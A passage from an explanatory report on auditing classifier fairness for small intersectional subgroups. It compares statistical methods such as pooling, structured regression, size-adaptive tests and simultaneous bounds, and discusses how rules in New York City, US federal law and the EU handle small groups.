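Both regressions beat raw rates and smoothing throughout, but allowing departures helped in only two of the four comparisons. A separate test measured how well each method predicted subgroups' rates in held-out records. The hierarchical model was never the best, but it was the only method that beat both raw rates and smoothing in all eight trials.

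The full-data values are an imperfect standard because they are medians of the estimates from all the methods. Most of these methods pool data in some way, so the medians can't show whether pooling gives the right answer for a subgroup with five members. Foulds and colleagues also tested the methods on partly synthetic data with known rates. The hierarchical model and an average of all the models came closest to those rates overall.

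A Bayesian model generates many plausible sets of rates. In that test, averaging the rates across the sets and then calculating ε worked better than calculating ε for each set and taking the median, which was sometimes far from the truth. This is probably because ε depends on the most extreme rates in each set, which biases it upward, as with the largest gap.

For COMPAS, the hierarchical model estimated that ε was about 0.5 higher for the program's predictions than for actual reoffending, with a 50% probability that the difference was between 0.35 and 0.65. A difference of 0.5 means the largest ratio between subgroups was about 1.6 times as large in the predictions as in the outcomes.

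### The objection from intersectionality

Pooling assumes that the effect of a combination of attributes is close to the sum of their separate effects. Crenshaw argued that this may not hold, because Black women can face treatment that neither Black men nor white women face. In the gerrymandering example, where a classifier approves only Black men and white women, race and gender each have no effect on their own, so the model's initial estimate of the approval rate would be 50% for all four subgroups.

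Defenders can reply that the term u_g exists for this case and will move the estimate away from the sum once the data support it. An example shows how much data that takes.

Suppose a bank approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women and 50% of Black men, and has plenty of data on each group. The odds of approval are 1.5 for white men and 1 for the other two groups, so being Black or being a woman divides the odds by 1.5. Applying both effects gives Black women odds of 0.67, or an approval rate of 40%, but their true rate is 10%. The table shows the most probable estimate for typical samples, with two values of σ. Under the model, about two thirds of such subgroups have rates between 29% and 52% when σ = 0.5, and between 20% and 64% when σ = 1.

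| Approvals | Raw rate | Smoothed (α = 1) | Pooled (σ = 0.5) | Pooled (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 31% | 20% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 13% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The reply is right with 500 Black women, and the interaction is easy to see. With only five, the pooled estimate for σ = 0.5 misses most of the interaction, and the 95% interval, roughly 16% to 52%, excludes the true rate.

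If the true rate were 40%, as the sum predicts, pooling at σ = 0.5 would reduce the typical error over repeated samples of five people from 22 points to 5. If the true rate were 10%, pooling would increase the typical error from 13 points to 23. The five decisions are weak evidence for either case over the other, since a bank with a true rate of 40% would still refuse all five women 8% of the time.

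By the usual power calculation, detecting a departure from 40% to 10% requires about 16 Black women, and detecting one from 40% to 30% requires about 180. The model also has to estimate σ from the data. With four subgroups, the data provide almost no evidence about σ, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Forty subgroups provide more evidence, but most of it comes from the large ones. The model then assumes that small subgroups depart from the sum about as much as large ones do, which an intersectional critic could also reasonably dispute.

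### Structured regression and evidence on interactions

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, pool data without a full Bayesian model. They predict each subgroup's rate from indicators for its attributes, an indicator for the subgroup itself and relevant facts such as its members' average number of earlier hospital visits. The method, a form of lasso regression, picks the coefficients that minimise

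Σ (predicted rate − raw rate)² / variance + λ · Σ |coefficient|

With λ = 0, the subgroup indicators can reproduce the raw rates exactly. With a very large λ, every coefficient except the constant is zero, so all subgroups get the same estimate. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on parts of the data left out of the fit, selects a value in between.

Herlihy and colleagues tested this on hospital records of patients with diabetes. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and drew samples of 5,000. The 32 subgroups defined by race, age and gender included eight with fewer than ten members in the sample, such as six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than raw rates across six performance measures, especially for subgroups with 25 members or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods did about as well, but neither has a standard procedure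 for confidence intervals.

The gain in certainty was smaller. Structured regression's confidence intervals were at best 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Including 56% more people in the data would narrow a standard interval by the same amount. For Hispanic women over 80, that would mean having about nine people instead of six.

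The same framework can test whether subgroups differ from the sum of their attributes' separate effects, by checking whether interaction terms improve the fit. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. After they averaged each speaker's error rates, the separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the differences. They concluded that the data didn't support an interaction, not that none existed. With about 26 speakers per subgroup, only a large interaction would have been easy to find.

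They also ran the test on partly synthetic data with known patterns. The test detected a real interaction that affected white patients aged 40 to 59, but it also reported an interaction between age and race in data where only the number of diagnoses mattered. A detected interaction is therefore a reason to look more closely at a subgroup. When the subgroup is small, failing to detect one is only weak evidence that none exists.

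### Borrowing from other users of the same model

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds an estimator from similar parts: a shared level, an effect for each attribute, effects for combinations of attributes, and a deviation for each subgroup. It estimates from the data how much each part varies. On the diabetes records and the Adult data, it was significantly more accurate than raw rates, structured regression and a simpler shrinkage method, with the largest gains for subgroups with little data.

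Khodak and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered, using an income classifier and US census data split by race, sex and age. Adding effects for single attributes improved the model's accuracy substantially, but adding effects for pairs of attributes made it slightly worse. This suggests that the classifier's errors could mostly be explained by adding up the separate effects of race, sex and age. But accuracy was averaged over subgroups, excluding those with fewer than 40 records in the full data, so one small subgroup that the classifier treated very differently would hardly have affected the result.

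*SureMap* can also use results from other organisations that run the same classifier. Khodak and colleagues trained the income classifier on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Combining data from these places improved the estimates in 48 of them, and typically halved the error compared with the raw rates. The organisations only need to share each subgroup's size and average result, plus an estimate of the variance. Adding data from just one other organisation was enough to help.

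Using data from several states answers the intersectional objection better than building a more elaborate model of one dataset. An estimate for Black women in one state can then draw on data about Black women in other states, as well as Black men and white women in the same state. This approach assumes that the classifier treats a subgroup similarly in different states, which auditors can check wherever the subgroup is large.

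### Tests that adapt to group size

An auditor may want to know only whether a subgroup's rate differs from everyone else's. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses one test for large subgroups and another for small ones. The large-sample test, called a Wald test, divides the gap by its standard error:

(r − R) / √[ r(1 − r)/n + R(1 − R)/N ]

Here r and n are the subgroup's approval rate and size, and R and N are those of everyone else.

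The Wald test fails in tiny subgroups. One subgroup in the Adult test data consisted of two girls under 18 with their race recorded as "Other", and the classifier predicted a low income for both, so r = 0. The first term under the square root then disappears, as if the auditor knew the subgroup's rate exactly. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gives the same interval because resampling two identical predictions always produces the same pair.

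The small-sample test works as follows:

1. Count the people approved and refused, inside and outside the subgroup.
2. Add 1 to each of the four counts. This is a Dirichlet prior with α = 1.
3. Draw many plausible sets of the four shares from the resulting distribution, and calculate the gap in approval rates for each set.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps. If it excludes zero, report a disparity.

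For the two girls, the interval runs from −19.0 to 48.8 points. With priors based on the training data instead, the upper end falls to between 0 and 4 points, so the interval still depends mostly on the prior. For a group of 1,522 people, all the methods give nearly the same interval.

The method uses the Wald test only if all four counts are at least 30, and otherwise switches to the small-sample test. A subgroup of 1,000 people with 20 approvals therefore gets the small-sample test. On the Adult data, this rule led to 1,097 reported disparities across 20 random splits and all the subgroups. Lowering the minimum count to 1 raised the total to 1,159, so using the Wald test when counts were too small probably produced dozens of false alarms.

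The small-sample test can't detect a disadvantage from fewer than a certain number of refusals, and that number depends on the classifier's overall refusal rate.

| Share of the population refused | Subgroup size | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

The last row comes from the case where the classifier refuses all n members. The lower end of the credible interval for the subgroup's refusal rate is then 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), which first exceeds 90% when n is 35. In a smaller subgroup, the test would find nothing even if the classifier refused every member. Ferrara calls this range of sizes a "no-power zone" in the doctoral thesis that includes this work.

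Reaching the minimum size doesn't make detection likely. If the classifier refuses 30% of the population and 60% of a subgroup, a sample of ten of its members would include at least six refusals only 63% of the time.

The test also raises false alarms somewhat too often. A classifier that refuses everyone at the same 30% rate would refuse six or more people out of ten 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test should allow in one direction. When a classifier refuses half the population, five refusals out of five are enough to report a disadvantage under the formula, though the result would not be significant under an exact test. An auditor who runs the test on hundreds of subgroups also needs to correct for multiple testing.

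### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

Credible intervals are only as reliable as their priors, as the pooled interval for Black women showed. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* accepts that Bayesian models may estimate fairness more accurately than raw rates, but prefers confidence intervals because they allow statistical analysis and ethical evaluation that Bayesian estimates do not. Cherian and Candès's simultaneous bounds require no assumption about how subgroups resemble one another.

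Cherian and Candès's method draws many bootstrap samples and recalculates every subgroup's disparity in each. It multiplies each disparity's change from the original estimate by a factor that is smaller for smaller subgroups, so that they don't dominate, and records the largest result in each sample. The 95th percentile of these results, t, sets the margins for all the subgroups. In the basic version, a subgroup with share w has a margin of t/w², which grows very quickly as w falls. The rescaled version makes the margin proportional to 1/√w, the best possible rate, down to a cutoff share that Cherian and Candès set at 1%. The table shows each margin as a multiple of the same version's margin for the whole population.

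| Group share | Basic version | Rescaled version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the rescaled margin for the whole population is 1 point, a subgroup with a 1% share has a usable margin of 10 points. For a subgroup with a 0.1% share, the bound is valid but uninformative.

In a simulation with 400 records, the method could certify 43% of acceptable groups with rescaling and 15% without it. The guarantee holds only for large samples. In this simulation, bounds designed to be right for every group in 90% of trials were right for every group in about 85%.

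Cherian and Candès found, with 90% confidence, that among defendants whom COMPAS labelled high-risk, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. Using a separate method for flagging disparities, they found that high-risk labels were less accurate than average for women, for women under 25 and for white women under 25. They also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, including white subgroups, for a high false positive rate, which a comparison by race alone would miss.

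### Better estimates do not change decisions

None of these methods changes a classifier's decisions. In the example of the five Black women, the bank refuses all five whether the method used estimates the approval rate at 0%, 14%, 20% or 31%.

Pooling can make a classifier look fairer than it is. In that example, the true gap between white men and Black women is 50 points, but the raw rates give 60 and the pooled estimate at σ = 0.5 gives 29. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards less disparity and could encourage overly optimistic conclusions, so they advise auditors to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

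A bank that switched from raw approval rates to pooled ones between two audits could report that it had halved the gap between subgroups without approving any more applicants. To measure the effect of mitigation, it has to use the same estimator and prior in both audits and publish the number of people in each subgroup next to the result.

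## Choosing which subgroups to protect when data are scarce

When a subgroup is too small to analyse, an auditor can merge it with another group, drop groups below a minimum size, check only marginal groups, collect more data, or report the result as undetermined. The choice affects who benefits and who is harmed.

### Merging, dropping and relying on marginal groups

Wang and colleagues point out that the AIF360 toolkit codes race as white or non-white to suit methods built for two groups. In the Adult census data, this merges four racial categories into "non-white". The table shows how many women in the full training set had a high income.

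| Women | Number | High income |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8,642 | 11.9% |
| Black | 1,555 | 5.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 346 | 12.4% |
| Native American | 119 | 10.1% |
| Other | 109 | 5.5% |
| All non-white | 2,129 | 7.1% |

Suppose a bank reweights these records until non-white women, as a merged group, have a high income as often as white women. Everyone in the merged group with the same outcome gets the same weight, so the odds of a high income rise by a factor of 1.77 in all four categories. The weighted rate becomes about 10% for Black women, which is still below the rate for white women, and about 20% for Asian and Pacific Islander women, who were slightly ahead of white women before the reweighting.

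Merging a very small subgroup with a large one can hide a model's errors on the small one. The COMPAS data used in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* include six Native American men aged 25 to 45 and 1,563 African-American men of the same age. If an auditor merges the two groups, the merged group's accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points lower when the model gets all six Native American men wrong than when it gets all six right.

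A minimum group size keeps the bank from reacting to noise, but it leaves out people in smaller groups. In the Adult data, a minimum of 300 people would exclude the 228 women in the two smallest categories. A minimum of 2% of the records, or 651 people, would also exclude Asian and Pacific Islander women. The classifier would still make decisions about all these women, but nobody would check those decisions for fairness.

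Checking only marginal groups, such as women and Native Americans, partly protects Native American women. They are 1.1% of the women in the data but 38% of the Native Americans, so treating them unfairly would hardly change the rate for women but could noticeably change the rate for Native Americans. Better treatment of Native American men could still hide the unfairness.

### Census experiments on merging

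Wang and colleagues tested merged categories with five fairness methods on 2018 census data from California. In one experiment, they trained each method with Asian and Pacific Islander people in one category, in two, or in more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. Whichever grouping they used, they measured the largest gap in true positive rates between the finest categories.

Training on the finest categories did not always give the smallest gap. For predicting travel time to work, the learner-auditor method of Kearns and colleagues gave the smallest gap overall, 3 points, with only two categories. This may be because models overfit small groups, or because some groups are similar enough to share a model. The experiment left out categories with fewer than 300 people, so it does not show what happens in categories of only tens of people, though overfitting would probably be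 worse.

A second experiment compared three ways of handling people whose recorded race was "Other": treating them as a separate group, reassigning each person to the race of whoever had the most similar features, and leaving them out of training. For predicting employment, a separate group often gave the best accuracy for these people. For predicting income, reassignment worked better with reweighting and with the reductions method.

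Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing training categories requires both experiments and knowledge of the context, but that evaluation should generally use the finest categories available. Merging groups during training can help a small group by giving the model more examples, but merging them during evaluation can hide whether that group benefited.

They also tested whether a model can learn to make predictions for Black women from other groups' data. They trained on one group at a time, using the same number of people from each, and measured AUROC for Black women. The 95% margins of error were 1 or 2 points.

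| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health coverage | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Travel time | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For predicting income, the choice of training group made little difference. For health coverage, the best mixture of white women and Black men did almost as well as training on Black women. For travel time, even the best mixture did worse than training on Black women, although the results were noisy. Using data from related groups may therefore be safe for one prediction but not another, even for the same subgroup.

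For evaluation, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how subgroups rank as well as the largest gap between them. True positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80% have the same largest gap as rates of 10%, 60% and 80%. Narrowing the gap can also leave the order of the groups unchanged. On the income data, the method of Kearns and colleagues cut the largest gap between four subgroups from 13.9 points to 6.7, but the subgroup with the lowest rate of high incomes still had the lowest true positive rate in every run. If many classifiers rank the same group last, even small gaps can add up for that group.

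With more subgroups, they measure the correlation between the subgroups' ranking by actual outcomes and their ranking by true positive rate. A high correlation suggests that the model reproduces an existing hierarchy. But sampling error makes the ranks of tiny subgroups unreliable and pulls the correlation towards zero, so a low correlation may only reflect a lack of data.

### Three requirements for a fairness measure

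Wang and colleagues left noisy measurements of small groups outside their study. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* focuses on them and proposes three requirements for a measure:

- **Minimal justice:** the standard must not be lower for some groups, particularly disadvantaged ones. Size-weighted measures fail, because they tolerate larger disparities in smaller groups.
- **Consistent conceptualization:** the measure must apply one idea of fairness to everyone. A definition that Molina and Loiseau proposed in 2022 fails, because it requires near-equality for most people but allows severe discrimination against a small number.
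- **Incentive compatibility:** the measure must not reward anyone for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Demographic parity fails on the latter count, since deliberate errors can equalise approval rates.

Size-weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its unfairness score is 0.01 · 0.70 = 0.007. If new data raise its share to 20% and the accuracies stay the same, the score becomes 0.14, so the classifier looks 20 times less fair. In the paper's experiments, adding records from a small subgroup raised that subgroup's unfairness score for every subgroup tested in two datasets and for most subgroups tested in two others. Adding records from all groups together did not have this effect.

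The paper proposes replacing equality with sufficiency, so that a classifier is fair if it performs well enough for every group. The paper's optimist and pessimist both use this standard and differ only on the burden of proof. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, also favour a minimum acceptable performance for all groups over parity regardless of the consequences. However, if the minimum were 70% accuracy, a classifier with 95% accuracy for one group and 71% for another would count as fair. Matos and colleagues warn that groups that benefit less at first may also be the first to suffer as a model's performance declines over time.

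On the Adult data, the optimist's score was 81% and the pessimist's was 69%. The optimist's score came from 4,256 white men in their fifties, for whom the classifier was 80% accurate. The pessimist's came from ten men in their sixties with race recorded as "Other", for whom it was about 87% accurate. The pessimist's score was low because this group was small, even though the classifier was more accurate for it than for the white men in their fifties.

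### When missing evidence decides the result

The table shows how many members a classifier has to get right for each verdict when the required accuracy is 70% and the significance level is 5%. It uses exact binomial probabilities because the paper's formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a subgroup has one member and the classifier is right about that person, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that 100% accuracy is certain.

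| Members | Fails even for the optimist | Undetermined | Passes even for the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 0–2 right | never |
| 5 | 0–1 right | 2–5 right | never |
| 10 | 0–4 right | 5–9 right | 10 right |
| 30 | 0–16 right | 17–25 right | 26–30 right |
| 100 | 0–61 right | 62–77 right | 78–100 right |

The optimist gives small subgroups very little protection. If the true accuracy for a subgroup of ten is only 50%, the classifier still passes 62% of the time. An optimist who checks forty subgroups must also correct for multiple testing. With a Bonferroni correction, the classifier would fail only if it classified at most one of the ten correctly.

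A pessimistic rule that requires a classifier to pass a test in every subgroup rejects almost every classifier. No classifier can pass in a subgroup with fewer than nine members, even if it makes no mistakes. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% in each of forty subgroups of 30 people has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing every test.

An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the middle column as undetermined. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to evaluating clinical models in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*. Their procedure flags very small intersectional groups with "support warnings" rather than treating the results as robust estimates. If mitigation seems to help a group of one or two patients, it treats this as a sign that more data may be needed.

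A hospital still has to decide whether to use a model with undetermined results. If it rejects the model, patients face the existing procedure, which may never have been audited by subgroup, so rejection is not automatically the cautious choice. The hospital could compare the two, taking into account how much harm an error would cause. A regulator has to prevent organisations from keeping results undetermined by not collecting data. It could accept undetermined results only for a limited time, or only from organisations that contribute their records to a pooled audit.

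### New York City's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category.

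*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York allows the auditor to leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include a justification for the exclusion, along with the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

The rule includes an example with 2,571 applicants in 14 intersectional categories. Three categories are small enough to exclude: Native American men (24 people), Native American women (17) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women (32). The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. This is the only intersectional ratio below 0.8, and the auditor may omit it. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

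A second example has only 168 applicants. A category with four people makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor cannot exclude it, even though each person's result changes its rate by 25 percentage points. Ten of the 14 impact ratios are below 0.8, but a tool that treated everyone alike could easily produce such results. If 14 categories of 12 people each had a true rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would average about 74%, and a category with an observed rate of 50% would have a ratio of about 0.67.

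A threshold for statistical reliability should be a minimum number of people, not a percentage. Under a percentage threshold, a category of four people can remain in a small audit, while an auditor with a million applicants can exclude a category of 19,000.

The city lets several employers pool their records, which helps with small categories, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on the pooled audit only if it contributes its own data. If the records are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the city has not defined statistical significance for this purpose. Auditors may not infer applicants' race or sex. The law does not require an employer to act on a poor result.

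Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Small numbers under the four-fifths rule

The federal 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, makes a finding of adverse impact less likely when numbers are small. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the difference is "based on small numbers" and not statistically significant. The regulations also say that a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

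In New York City's first example, the selection rate of the 17 Native American women differs from that of the white men, who had the highest rate, by less than one standard error. Even if the tool had selected only six of the women, for a ratio of 0.68, the difference would not be statistically significant. Requiring significance protects employers from accusations based on chance differences, but it makes a real disparity against such a small group very hard to prove.

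*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and flags many fair procedures. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) projected that it would rescind the guidelines containing the rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. New York City defines the impact ratio in its own rules, so a federal repeal would not remove that calculation.

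### European law and the privacy cost of more data

Wolters's *Beyond Silos* explains that EU law generally treats each ground of discrimination separately. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, a pension scheme refused a survivor's pension to a member's same-sex partner because the couple had registered their partnership after the member reached an age limit. The European Court of Justice found no discrimination, and critics objected that it had not properly considered age and sexual orientation together. Protecting every combination would be a huge task, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 protected attributes. Wolters counts 131,036 combinations of two to fifteen of them, before dividing people by their values on each attribute.

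Checking even a few combinations requires sensitive data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process data on matters such as race, health and sexual orientation when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

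These safeguards make small subgroups harder to audit. A provider cannot accumulate data on a rare subgroup over many years if it deletes its records, or pool data with other organisations if it cannot share them. Sharing only each subgroup's size and average result, as Khodak and colleagues do, reduces the problem, but the average for a subgroup with one member reveals that person's result.

Publishing audit results carries the same risk. In New York City, the summary must include the selection rate even for an excluded category. If only one Native American woman applied, anyone who knew she had applied could infer from a 0% rate that the tool had rejected her. An auditor could withhold rates for categories below a minimum size, but the public would then not know how the tool treated people in those categories.

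Collecting more data can also burden the people the audit is meant to protect. Members of a small subgroup would have to answer more questions, and a larger share of them would have to take part to produce a useful sample. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* accepts privacy as a legitimate reason for an organisation not to collect more data, but rejects the wish to keep a good fairness score as a reason.

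### Categories that do not fit

Larger samples do not help if the categories are wrong. Wang and colleagues note that multiracial and non-binary people often have to choose between a category that does not describe them and "Other". Some broad categories have political origins, such as "Asian Pacific Islander", which dates from the late 1960s, when activists sought to unite disparate groups. Its members face very different forms of discrimination. Even "Other" can have a specific meaning, since 97% of the people who chose it as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic.

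New York City's worked examples use two categories for sex and a single category for everyone with more than one race. The first example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race, almost 15 times the number of Native American women. The auditor must report how many people are in this unknown group but need not report how often the tool selected them, so readers can see less about how they were treated than they can for an excluded category.

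Some researchers have proposed clustering algorithms to find better categories. Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution, because an algorithm might assign a non-binary person to the wrong gender. Another proposal, to let people belong to several categories to different degrees, may describe them better but does not add data.

Fixed categories can be defended on practical grounds because people who discriminate often act on crude categories, so a broad category can help detect discrimination even if it describes its members badly. An auditor could let people describe themselves in detail and combine the answers for a particular analysis, but nobody can recover detailed identities from a form that offered only "white" and "non-white".

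The reporting requirements behind official categories can also be withdrawn. New York City takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1, a federal report on employers' workforces. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the requirement to file it.
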